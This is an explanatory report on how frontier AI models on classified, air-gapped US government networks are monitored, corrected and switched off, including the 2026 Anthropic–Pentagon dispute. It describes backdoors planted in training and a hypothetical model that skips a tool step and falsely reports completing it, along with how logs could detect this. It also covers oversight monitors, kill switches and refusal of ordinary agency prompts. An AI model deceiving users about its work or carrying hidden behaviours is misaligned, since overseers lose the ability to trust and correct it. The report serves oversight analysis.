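# Updating or Removing Frontier AI Models on Classified and Air-Gapped Government Networks

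## Classified networks, and what it means to run a frontier model on one

A classified network is a computer network that a government uses to store and process secret information. American ones have no ordinary connection to the internet, a separation called an air gap. Since 2024, some of these networks have run frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses of Claude, a model developed by his company, Anthropic.

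The air gap that protects secrets also shuts out the model's developer. If ChatGPT starts giving dangerous answers on the public internet, OpenAI can change it on the company's own servers, and users get the corrected version with their next question. A copy on a classified network stays uncorrected until someone brings the fix across the gap and an official approves it. How much work this takes depends on the kind of network, which part of the system is at fault, and who holds that part.

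### The tiers, from sensitive to Top Secret

The US government grades cloud services by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) assesses commercial services against common standards for all federal agencies. Its top grade, FedRAMP High, is for the most sensitive unclassified data, whose breach could do severe or catastrophic harm. FedRAMP's *Important Considerations* lists law enforcement, emergency services, financial, and health systems as the usual examples.

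FedRAMP (2026) is replacing these labels. Low and Moderate have become Classes B and C, and the program plans to pilot Class D, the successor to High, in late 2026. The new rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027, FedScoop reported. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), the program now calls its approval a "certification" to avoid confusion with an authorization to operate, which is an agency's own decision to let a system run. The approvals that matter for the models discussed here came under the old names.

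The Pentagon has a scale of its own, the impact levels. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which sets the security requirements for military cloud services, defines them in DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025):

- **Level 2** holds public information and other unclassified data that needs little protection.
- **Level 4** holds controlled unclassified information, which is unclassified but which a law, regulation or government-wide policy restricts.
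- **Level 5** holds controlled information that needs more protection, and the unclassified data of national security systems, meaning systems for intelligence, military command, weapons and similar purposes.
- **Level 6** holds classified information up to Secret.

There is no level 1 or 3. Levels 5 and 6 both add requirements to the FedRAMP High controls. According to the security vendor Armis, a July 2025 revision changed the boundary between levels 4 and 5 by reserving level 5 for officially designated national security systems.

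For anyone who has to fix a model, the most important difference is between levels 5 and 6. Military users reach a level 4 or 5 service over NIPRNet, an unclassified network with guarded gateways to the internet. They reach a level 6 service over SIPRNet, the military's Secret network, or another approved private circuit. DISA also requires the provider to use the level 6 infrastructure only for level 6 service and keep it separate from its other systems. DISA expects the result to be "an exact or close copy" of the commercial service, but the copy is a separate installation, so correcting the commercial version does not correct it.

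News coverage often blurs the line between classified networks and secure unclassified ones. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's widely used AI portal, is secure but unclassified. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that ChatGPT had joined the portal after months of security testing, but the approval covered only unclassified work. The same limit applied to xAI's Grok, which arrived the same day on a portal that already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

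DISA's guide covers only systems up to Secret. Top Secret clouds come under ICD 503, a directive of the Director of National Intelligence. Amazon Web Services (AWS) opened the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work in 2014. In 2017 it added a Secret region, which is a group of data centres run as a unit. AWS describes its Top Secret cloud as completely isolated, physically and by network, with cleared US citizens supporting it around the clock. Officials also use the term "Impact Level 7", which is not on DISA's scale. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes it as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

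Some sites are fully disconnected, even from the Top Secret clouds. A Top Secret cloud region is cut off from the internet but still links users in many places, so a new model installed there can serve all of them. A standalone server room in a secure building or a computer aboard a ship may lack even that link. Each disconnected site needs a separate delivery and a check that the delivery worked.

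### What a deployment consists of

A working deployment of a model has several parts, and different organizations hold them. The weights are the numbers that training produces, stored as files, and anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model. Serving software loads the weights onto chips, passes in each request and returns the answer. Filters can block a request or an answer, while monitors only keep a record. The model may also have tools for searching an agency's documents, using a database or operating programs on a user's behalf. Most users see none of this directly because they work in a product built by an integrator, such as Palantir's Maven Smart System, which military staff use for intelligence and operations.

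| Part | What it does | Who usually holds it on a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine how the model responds | Whoever runs the hardware; the developer keeps its own original |
| Serving software | Runs the weights and returns answers | Cloud provider or integrator |
| Filters and monitors | Block or record requests and answers | Differs from one vendor's arrangement to the next |
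| Tools and data | Give the model information and let it act | Government system owner, often with the integrator |
| Integrator's product | Gives users their screens and workflows | Integrator |

The filters and monitors vary most. The best evidence on Anthropic's arrangement is the undisputed facts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the company's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the variant for national security users, has only a limited monitor, which records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene. Anthropic cannot see the scores. Its restrictions on military use were purely contractual, because it had no technical means to enforce them.

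OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a different arrangement, a classified deployment that is "cloud-only, with a safety stack that we run". OpenAI's role includes running and updating classifiers, small models that check what goes into or comes out of the main one. This is a vendor's description of its own contract, whereas the facts about Claude Gov went before a court and the government did not dispute them. If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI has a way to tighten controls on a deployed model that Anthropic lacked. On an isolated network, doing so would still require cleared staff inside or an approved route for bringing in updates.

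The government system owner holds the authorization to run the system, the one part that is not software. A government authorizing official must accept the risk of running the system before the other parts may run.

### Three designs, and who holds the weights

In one common design, a cloud provider runs the model inside an isolated region, as Microsoft does with OpenAI's models in its Secret and Top Secret clouds. The provider's cleared staff manage the weights on the provider's machines, and agencies send requests to a service without handling the files. The provider can install a replacement once and make it available to every customer in the region, but agencies depend on the provider to install the new model and delete the old one.

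An agency can also run the model itself, on hardware in its own building. The government then has the weights on its own disks and can keep using them regardless of what the developer or a cloud company does. It also has to maintain the system, and outsiders have less visibility into it. For example, FedRAMP does not cover private clouds that serve a single organization and sit entirely within federal facilities. Open-weight models, which anyone may download, suit this design because no vendor has to agree to hand over the files.

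In the remaining design, the developer delivers the model to an integrator, a contractor that builds it into a product. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's role in deploying on Pentagon systems was limited to providing the model, either to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor. Defence users reached Claude Gov through partner platforms. Under this design, the developer may have no direct contract with the people who use its model. The integrator's product may also depend on how that particular model behaves, in which case replacing the model means reworking the product too.

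Real deployments mix these designs. Phillips (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels*, names Palantir as an early adopter of OpenAI's models inside Microsoft's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Palantir, the integrator, owns the product, while Microsoft, the cloud provider, runs the model. An order addressed to "the vendor" could go to a company that has no access to the model files.

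### Why a deployed model stays as it is

Training a model means adjusting its billions of weights until it responds the way the developer wants. The weights then stay fixed, even while the model answers questions, so it can read a secret document during one task and retain nothing of it afterwards. William Chappell, Microsoft's chief technology officer for strategic missions, presented this as a security feature when he announced the first Top Secret deployment. He said the aim was to keep the model "clean", so that it could not absorb secrets from one user's questions and reveal them later (Manson, 2024, *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*).

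The same property became a legal issue in 2026. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, had warned in a memorandum that Claude might "drift" as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the company could disable or alter it during military operations. Anthropic answered with evidence that a deployed model cannot change on its own and that the company cannot access, alter or shut it down. The California court noted that the government offered nothing to rebut this. The evidence seems decisive about the weights, but the system's behaviour can still shift when somebody connects a new tool, loads different documents or rewrites the standing instructions. A model that was safe when it only read reports may not be safe once it can send orders.

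Fixed weights also explain why a model can't be patched like ordinary software. Engineers can fix a fault in a conventional program by rewriting the faulty lines and sending out a few changed files. A model's tendency to invent sources or obey a malicious instruction arises from a great many weights acting together, so there is no single line to correct. To remove the tendency, the developer has to train the model further or train another one, then test the result broadly, because training that fixes one fault can disrupt other behaviour. The customer then receives a different model. The US District Court for the Northern District of California recorded as undisputed that Claude cannot be "updated" like conventional software and that a newly trained model must completely replace the old one.

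Fine-tuning, a further, smaller round of training that developers or customers can give a model, is a partial exception because some methods store the changes in a compact add-on file. Chappell told DefenseScoop (*Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use*, 2024) that government users of the Top Secret service could fine-tune the model and add their own data. An add-on file may be easier to carry across the air gap, but the combination still behaves as a new model and needs testing as one. If an agency has tuned a model on secret material, the developer has never seen the version in use and may be unable to reproduce a fault in it. A replacement model will also arrive without the agency's tuning.

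The other parts of a deployment are ordinary software, or close to it, and engineers can change them without changing the weights. They can patch a security hole in the serving software, rewrite the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) in minutes, or cut off a tool that the model has misused. They can also add a filter that blocks a whole class of requests while the developer trains a replacement model. These measures limit the fault but don't fix it, since the model can still do whatever the filter blocks. They also require something in place that can intervene, which Claude Gov's monitor could not do.

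### Which models arrived, and when

Microsoft switched on a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 in its air-gapped Top Secret cloud in early May 2024, after 18 months of work. Microsoft's Chappell said that about 10,000 people could in theory use it, but the intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit it. Phillips, also of Microsoft, dates the Top Secret authorization to early 2025, roughly eight months or more after the model was switched on. Approval for FedRAMP High and levels 4 and 5 came in September 2024, and approval for level 6 in February 2025.

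Intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025. Both dates are undisputed in the California case. Claude received approval for FedRAMP High and levels 4 and 5 in June 2025. Amodei says that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified networks, while Microsoft says that its GPT-4 service was the first major language model to run fully cut off from the internet. Both claims may be true, since Microsoft, not OpenAI, installed the GPT-4 service in 2024.

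*Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) reported that the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. The contracts were for developing uses of AI for national security missions, though accounts of military AI sometimes treat them as the moment when all four companies entered classified systems. Claude was in government use well before the contracts. OpenAI announced its agreement to deploy on the Pentagon's classified network only on 28 February 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, just after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over contract terms.

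On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the War Department, announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy AI at levels 6 and 7. Breaking Defense found that some of the companies were still settling the details, and the Pentagon did not say when any model would be available. Firmer evidence of use came in September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael told reporters about 90% of the classified work that had run on Anthropic's models had moved elsewhere, and that users of Maven were working with newer versions of ChatGPT and with Grok. For the other companies, the May agreements alone don't show that a model is running on these networks.

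### Reasons to act on a deployed model

A security flaw is the most familiar reason to intervene. Administrators can patch a flaw in the serving software, but they can remove one in the weights, such as a hidden behaviour planted during training, only by switching to a different model. Michael's memorandum raised the possibility of such backdoors in Claude. The government later conceded in court that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so the concern applies equally to the models that replaced it.

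Unsafe behaviour is harder to identify, because it can occur when nothing is broken or compromised. A model can pursue goals its developers did not intend or make bad judgements, and the danger grows when it acts through tools with little supervision. Grok provided a public example shortly before xAI won its Pentagon contract. After an update, it produced racist and antisemitic comments and in one instance called itself "MechaHitler", as Albon recounted. A developer can withdraw such an update from its own servers, but on a classified network someone with access would first have to notice the behaviour, then find a way to describe it to a developer who may not be allowed to see the prompts that caused it.

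The last reason is a broken relationship with the vendor, which led to the best-documented removal. The Pentagon removed Claude after a dispute about permitted uses, but the model still worked, so a six-month phase-out was tolerable. If officials believed a model was dangerous, they could not wait that long. Each day of use would add to the risk, but switching the model off would halt any work that depended on it. Michael conceded in September that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", so no second model would have been ready to take over if Claude itself had been faulty.

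## What the developer and the government can see and change after deployment

The developer of a model on the public internet learns about faults from user complaints, press reports and its own monitoring. On a classified network, only government staff and cleared contractors see the model at work, and most of them cannot discuss what they see with the people who trained it. This leaves the evidence of a fault with the government, although the developer has most of the knowledge needed to explain it.

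### Who would notice a fault

Users will usually be the first to notice if a model refuses work or makes an obvious mistake. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) because the agency was using the commercial model instead of the government variant. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem once it learned of it. The problem was easy to notice and report because the staff could see each refusal, and no secrecy rule is known to have kept them from telling the company. A wrong answer that looks right is much harder to catch, especially for an analyst who asked for a summary because they had no time to read the documents.

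The system's owner and the integrator can look for less obvious faults in the system's records, if it keeps them. Claude Gov's risk scores rate what the user typed, so they seem better suited to catching a user with bad intentions than a model that mishandles an innocent request. If the model acts through tools, comparing what it told the user with what the tools recorded would be more useful. This could show, for example, that a model searched only two databases after reporting that it had searched four. But someone has to make the comparison, and the cloud provider's staff may have no reason to. They would notice an outage or a damaged file, but the service would appear to be working normally if the model gave a fluent false answer.

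Rare faults are more likely to surface outside the classified network, where the developer and independent researchers can run the public version many thousands of times. Anthropic relied on such knowledge in its negotiations with the Pentagon. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the company's proposed limits on military use came from understanding how its models behave, including "their capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". These findings may not fully apply to the government's model, which may be a variant with different training or an older version that the public no longer uses.

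### What Anthropic could see and do

The most detailed public evidence about a vendor's access concerns Claude, because the Pentagon justified excluding Anthropic partly by saying it feared the company would interfere with the model during operations. *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) reported that Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, replied in a sworn declaration in March 2026 that the company had "never had the ability to cause Claude to stop working".

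According to the news site AIChief's summary of the declaration, Anthropic has no backdoor and no "kill switch" that could disable the model remotely. It also cannot push an update on its own, because the Pentagon would have to approve any change and take action to install it. According to the California court, the cloud providers and the Pentagon both test each new model before it goes into use. *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026) reports that Anthropic repeated the kill-switch statement in its opening brief to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

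Anthropic's view of the system is as limited as its control over it. The California court found it undisputed that the company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or directly observe how the Pentagon uses the model. Since the risk scores were also unreadable, Anthropic could have learned of a fault in a classified deployment only if somebody told it.

All of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in the answer. It still deserves considerable weight because the government, which controls the networks and had a strong incentive to contradict the company, eventually conceded the point about access to deployed models. The government also told the court that it was auditing Anthropic's installed technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but it did not claim that the audit had found any wrongdoing.

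Even without a kill switch, a model could contain a hidden behaviour planted during training, which would need no connection to the developer. The government's lawyers raised a similar concern as a fallback argument, saying that a future model might contain a vendor's modification that is hard to detect. According to Courthouse News, Anthropic replied that the Pentagon has opportunities to view and test any update, and that the company cannot alter an update after deployment.

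That did not satisfy two of the three appeals judges. At the hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The majority, which included Rao, reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through the training of each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using AI systems "trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). Even a developer with no control over the current model has a great deal of influence over its replacement. The judges' point holds for safety as well as supply, because the Pentagon can always decline an update, but it would then keep any fault in the installed model.

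Anthropic learned about one sensitive use of Claude, apparently through people. An Anthropic executive asked a Pentagon software vendor about the model's use in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny, media reports that Anthropic submitted to the appeals court said the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, but Michael, the Pentagon under secretary, still cited the question as a reason to doubt the company.

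Michael also objected to an idea that he said Anthropic's leaders had raised in December 2025, that the Pentagon would call the company in real time to seek an exception to one of its usage limits. He described this as an "approval role" in operations. The calls would also have given Anthropic one of its few ways to see how the military was using the model. An engineer checking whether Claude worked reliably in an operation may have to ask much the same questions as an executive who objects to the operation, so after this dispute other vendors have a reason not to ask them.

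### How the OpenAI and Google arrangements differ

OpenAI describes much closer involvement in its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon. It says it runs the filters and keeps "full discretion" over them. Cleared OpenAI engineers will help the government on site, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". The company also rules out edge devices, which are computers outside the data centre, such as one aboard a drone. That restriction makes faults easier to handle because it keeps the model in a small number of places.

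On this account, OpenAI could see and stop things that Anthropic could not. OpenAI says the set-up will let it "independently verify" that nobody uses its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions. To do that, its staff or classifiers would need to examine at least some of what passes through the system. It is odd that the Pentagon accepted a vendor with this much control over a running system when its case against Anthropic rested on fear of vendor interference.

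It is uncertain how much of this holds in practice. OpenAI does not specify which records its cleared staff may read, or whether it may suspend the service if the model itself proves unsafe. If the government breaks the terms, the remedy OpenAI names is terminating the contract. The agreement also excludes the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, which would need a new agreement. An agency that gets an OpenAI model by another route, such as Microsoft's Top Secret cloud, therefore can't assume that the same cleared staff are monitoring it.

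*Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a model less inclined to refuse requests. OpenAI says it is not providing models with the "guardrails off". Both statements could be true, since a developer can train a model to refuse less and still put filters around it. The filters would then have more to catch, so it would matter more who controls them.

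Google appears to have given the government control over the safety settings of its Gemini models. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google's April 2026 contract lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified work for any lawful purpose, and that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. The contract gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to wording quoted in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. Both outlets rely on reporting by The Information, a technology news site. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind research scientist who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, described the terms similarly in a post quoted by Fortune (2026).

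The clause on safety settings could either help or hinder the response to a fault. If a model began to misbehave, the Pentagon could ask for stricter filters and Google would have to help, but Google seems to have no way to insist on them. Google may have even less control if the Pentagon runs Gemini on the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud, which has no connection to the company. Google could then supply new settings, but someone on site would have to install them.

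| Vendor | What it can see of classified use | What it can change or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Gov) | No prompts and no risk scores | Nothing in a deployed model; it can supply a new one |
| OpenAI (2026 agreement) | Enough to check its three limits, by its own account | Its filters, by its own account |
| Google (2026 contract, as reported) | Unclear | Safety settings, at the government's request; no veto over lawful use |

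In all of these arrangements, whoever runs the hardware can physically stop the model. A cloud provider can shut down the service, and an agency can unplug its own server. But it is hard for these operators to know when they should, so it is important that warnings reach them.

### Getting a warning in

If the developer finds a fault in the public version, its warning has to get from the low side, the less classified of the two networks, to people working on the high side. Secrecy is not much of an obstacle, because a description of a public model's behaviour contains no government secrets. An official can read the developer's email at an unclassified desk, then walk into the secure room and pass on the warning. Test files take longer because the high side's staff have to check them before letting them in.

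Finding the people who need the warning is harder. A developer that supplied the model through an integrator knows which versions it delivered, but may not know which ones are still running, on how many systems, or with which tools. The integrator or a Pentagon office would have to find that out and pass the warning on to each site.

The contracts partly require this exchange. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract records that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The agreements that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed in July 2025 all contain an "information sharing" provision for a two-way exchange of data. But these were contracts for prototypes, and many of the pages are heavily redacted. The records include one contract for OpenAI's classified deployment, but The Intercept was still waiting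 for the other companies' equivalent documents. A general promise to share information is also weaker than a duty to report a dangerous behaviour by a deadline. The contract language that OpenAI has published contains no such duty, though redacted or classified terms may include one.

Firmer rules exist for cyberattacks. A standard clause in the Pentagon's purchasing regulations, DFARS 252.204-7012, has long required contractors to report within 72 hours any cyber incident that affects their systems holding protected defence information. A developer's discovery that its model misleads people does not clearly count as a cyber incident, because nobody has broken into anything. The developer may well warn the government anyway, but it can then choose when to do so and how much detail to give.

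OpenAI also says the Pentagon planned to convene a working group of leaders from the AI companies, the cloud providers and the Pentagon's policy and operational staff. The group could agree on a contact list and a standard form for warnings before anyone needs them. But OpenAI describes it as a forum for dialogue on emerging capabilities, privacy and national security, which suggests a broader and slower agenda.

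### Getting an incident report out

Much stricter controls apply to sending the developer information about a fault on the high side. A useful incident report would include the prompt, the documents the model had read, the answer, and a log of what its tools did, any of which may be classified. Under Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009 to set the general US rules on classified information, a person needs an official finding of eligibility, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a "need to know" before seeing such material. Before anyone else can see the report, an official has to review it and remove whatever is classified.

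That review can remove the information the developer needs to reproduce a fault. For example, if a model invents a source only when it reads a certain type of intercepted message, the developer needs to know what was in the message, but the report may have to leave it out. Government staff can write an unclassified imitation and check that it triggers the same fault, but this takes skill and time and may not work. If it doesn't, the developer receives a report of a fault it can't reproduce.

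Cleared employees can get around some of these limits. According to the California court, the Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, which enabled the company to support classified projects. Officials could therefore have shown an unedited report to cleared Anthropic staff who needed to know. OpenAI's cleared researchers are in a similar position and may already be on site. But they can't take the transcript back to the office, where most of their colleagues and the model's training machines are. They can bring back only what a reviewer approves, or a general idea of what to look for.

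Some information has come out, since part of Anthropic's role was to respond to the Pentagon's feedback and requests when the Pentagon evaluated a model. Ramasamy also stated that, apart from the negotiations over usage limits, Anthropic had "only ever received positive feedback" about Claude's performance from government customers. That may mean that Claude worked well, but Anthropic could also have received only positive feedback if users had noticed faults and nobody had cleared a report for release. The statement is therefore weak evidence of how safe the model was in use.

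### An example: a model that deceives its users

Take a developer that is testing the public version of its model on agentic tasks, in which the model carries out a series of steps with tools instead of answering a single question. In one run out of 2,000, the model skips a step and tells the user that it completed it. A closely related version is at work on a Secret network, where it searches databases and drafts reports. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

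The developer can tell the government a good deal without seeing anything secret:

- which versions show the behaviour, and whether the government variant shares their training;
- what kinds of task and tool bring it out, with prompts that reproduce it;
- how often it happened and how the testers caught it;
- what might contain it for now, such as having a person confirm each step.

The developer can't tell the government whether the model has deceived anyone on the Secret network. It doesn't know what tasks the analysts give the model, and an agency's own fine-tuning or instructions may have made deception more or less common.

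The government can start by running the developer's prompts on an isolated copy of its own version. It can then write tests that resemble its real work, as it already does before approving a model. A small test that finds nothing is weak evidence that the classified version is safe, because rare faults take many runs to find. If a fault occurs in one of every 2,000 runs, a test of 500 runs has about a 78% chance of missing it (0.9995^500). The government would need about 6,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault, or about 12,000 if its checkers catch only half the deceptions.

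Old logs may be more useful than new tests. If the system has carried out 50,000 tasks and kept complete tool records, the same rate would have produced about 25 deceptions already. The government can search for them by comparing the model's reports with what the tools did, which would also show whether anyone had relied on a false report. The developer can't do this for Claude Gov or any other system whose records it can't see. OpenAI's cleared staff might be able to, depending on what the Pentagon lets them read.

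If the search turns up three suspicious cases, the government still can't easily tell whether they come from the fault the developer found or from something local, like a badly written instruction. To tell, it needs the developer's knowledge of how the model was trained and how related versions behave. The developer can train a new model that passes all of its public tests, but it cannot show that the new model has stopped deceiving people on classified tasks. Each side needs the other's results, and anything sent out of the classified network has to pass a review.

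Before it has those answers, the government can take away the model's tools and limit it to answering questions from documents. The model could then no longer skip steps in a database search, though it might still mislead people in other ways. Analysts would have to do the searches themselves in the meantime.

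## Who has the authority to switch the model off

Switching off one copy of a model can take only minutes. Stopping every copy, or keeping the model off after a commander complains, requires an official with wider authority, who usually takes longer to act. The speeds in this table are rough estimates for a decision made after deliberation.

| Who | Legal basis | What they can stop | Likely speed |
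|---|---|---|---|
| Operator or system owner | Day-to-day control of the system | The model on that system | Minutes to hours |
| Authorizing official | DoD Instruction 8510.01; ICD 503 for intelligence systems | Systems that the official authorizes | Hours to days |
| Cyber Defense Command | Authority delegated from US Cyber Command | Systems across the military's networks | Hours to days |
| NSA director, as national manager | National Security Directive 42; National Security Memorandum 8 | National security systems in any agency | Days |
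| Pentagon chief information officer | 10 U.S.C. 142 and the Secretary's delegation | All Pentagon systems | Days to order, months to complete |
| Secretary of Defense | 10 U.S.C. 113, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and 41 U.S.C. 4713 | All Pentagon systems, and the vendor's future sales | Days to order, months to complete |
| President | Constitutional control of the executive branch | Systems in every federal agency | Hours to order, months to complete |
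| Congress | Legislation | Anything the government runs | Months to years |

### The people closest to the system

The system owner, meaning the office responsible for running a system, can disable it without a legal finding. Staff can close user accounts, disconnect a tool or shut down the service. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered civilian agencies to stop using Claude. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the General Services Administration immediately suspended all Anthropic models on its shared AI platform, and the Office of Personnel Management immediately blocked access to Claude. On a classified network, cleared staff would have to do this work, but it should take them no longer.

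The system owner has authority only over their own system. If five offices each run a copy of the same model, the owner of one copy can't switch off the other four and may not know they exist. The owner also has a mission to carry out, and if they depend on the model to finish reports by the evening, they have a strong reason to treat an odd result as a one-off.

Under DoD Instruction 8510.01, the Pentagon's main rule on approving information systems, the authorizing official can authorize a system, authorize it with conditions, or deny authorization, in which case the system may not operate. Conditions are often the better choice for a faulty model because the official can take away its tools without stopping all work.

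Authorizations cover whole systems, so an official who wants to stop a model inside a product like Maven must either order the integrator to remove it or stop the whole product. DISA authorizes commercial cloud services for use across the Pentagon, so its authorizing official has more reach and could withdraw approval from a service that supplies the model to many systems. The intelligence agencies have their own authorizing officials under ICD 503, and a Pentagon official's decision does not bind them.

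### Orders that cross many systems

The Department of Defense Cyber Defense Command, part of US Cyber Command, can also order any part of the Pentagon to install a patch, block traffic or disconnect a system. Its job is to keep intruders out and networks working, and it is used to acting within hours. A model with a planted backdoor clearly falls within that job. It is less clear whether a model that gives analysts bad advice does, because the network itself is working properly.

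The same problem limits the director of the National Security Agency (NSA). A 1990 presidential directive made the director the "national manager" for national security systems, and National Security Memorandum 8, which President Biden signed in January 2022, added the power to issue binding directives to agencies that run them. In an emergency, the director can order an agency to take any lawful action to protect such a system. This is the main power held by an official below the president that covers both the Pentagon's and other agencies' classified systems. But the memorandum limits this power to threats to information security, and a model that deceives its users may not qualify unless it also damages data or gives someone unauthorized access.

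The Pentagon's chief information officer has wider authority to act because the CIO sets policy for all of the department's technology. In early March 2026, the CIO told every component to remove Anthropic's products from "all DoW systems and networks" within 180 days and to write the restriction into current and future contracts. The CIO could also order components to switch off a dangerous model within a week, but each component would still have to find its copies and switch them off.

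### Why CISA cannot give the order

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issues emergency cybersecurity orders for the Department of Homeland Security. A 2014 law, codified at 44 U.S.C. 3553, lets the department issue binding directives to civilian agencies, but it excludes national security systems. The emergency powers also don't cover other sensitive Pentagon and intelligence agency systems that fall outside the definition of a national security system.

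The split dates from 1987, when Congress put civilian computer security under a civilian agency and left classified systems to the military side, partly so that neither would control the other. As a result, if CISA learned that a model was dangerous and ordered civilian agencies to stop using it, a copy on a Secret network would keep running until the NSA, the Pentagon or someone closer to the system issued a separate order. CISA can share the warning, and the two sides are supposed to tell each other about their directives, but the people on the classified side have to decide for themselves whether to act.

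### The Secretary, the president and Congress

The Secretary of Defense has legal authority over the whole department and needs no special statute to order any part of it to stop using a product. The California court, which ruled against the government on almost everything else, noted that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". Its preliminary injunction of March 2026 didn't require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent a lawful move to other vendors.

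The Secretary's authority is limited outside the department. On 27 February, Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity" with Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute supported this ban and did not try to defend it.

A president can extend an order to every agency, and Trump did so in a Truth Social post a little over an hour before Hegseth's announcement. The California court rejected Anthropic's claim that he had violated the separation of powers, but found the order was unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. A presidential order based on test results showing that a model was unsafe would be much easier to defend.

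Congress can order a removal that no official may reverse. For instance, the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to exclude AI made by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Congress passed the act in December 2025, about 11 months after DeepSeek's R1 model drew worldwide attention. Such a law can permanently ban a supplier, but it takes far too long to pass to deal with a dangerous model that is already running.

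### What the developer can do, and what may follow

A developer that can't reach its deployed model can still warn the government, refuse to supply new versions, or end the contract. Refusing new versions gives the developer some leverage because the installed model gradually falls behind newer ones. But none of these steps turns off the installed model, and refusing could make a safety problem worse by leaving the government with a faulty version and no replacement. The contract determines whether the government may keep using the weights after it ends.

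Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon off Claude if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong vendor. Even so, Trump told Anthropic to be helpful during the six-month phase-out or face "major civil and criminal consequences".

Hegseth had made two other threats on 24 February, at a meeting with Amodei. If Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" of its models by 5 p.m. on 27 February, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions. That 1950 law lets the president require companies to accept contracts necessary for national defence and to fill them ahead of other work. Using it would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, whereas the designation treated it as a danger. The California court took this contradiction as evidence that the government did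 not really fear sabotage.

It is doubtful that the Defense Production Act would have worked. Federal rules under the act, at 15 C.F.R. 700.13, let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale or payment. Anthropic could have argued that its limits on use were such terms, and the government could have replied that the exception covers matters like price and delivery. The Pentagon chose the designation instead, so no court has decided the point. Even if the act applied, it would be better suited to making a company deliver an existing model than to getting a good fix from reluctant engineers.

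### Two exclusion laws with different definitions

The Pentagon based its designation on two laws. Congress wrote the first, now 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it worried that global supply chains left military networks open to attack. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and applies across the government. The two laws define "supply chain risk" in similar terms, but the courts decided the two cases on the few words that differ.

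| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Who may use the law | The Pentagon | The head of any executive agency |
| What it covers | National security systems and items bought for them | Information technology bought by the agency |
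| Where a company can sue | A federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |

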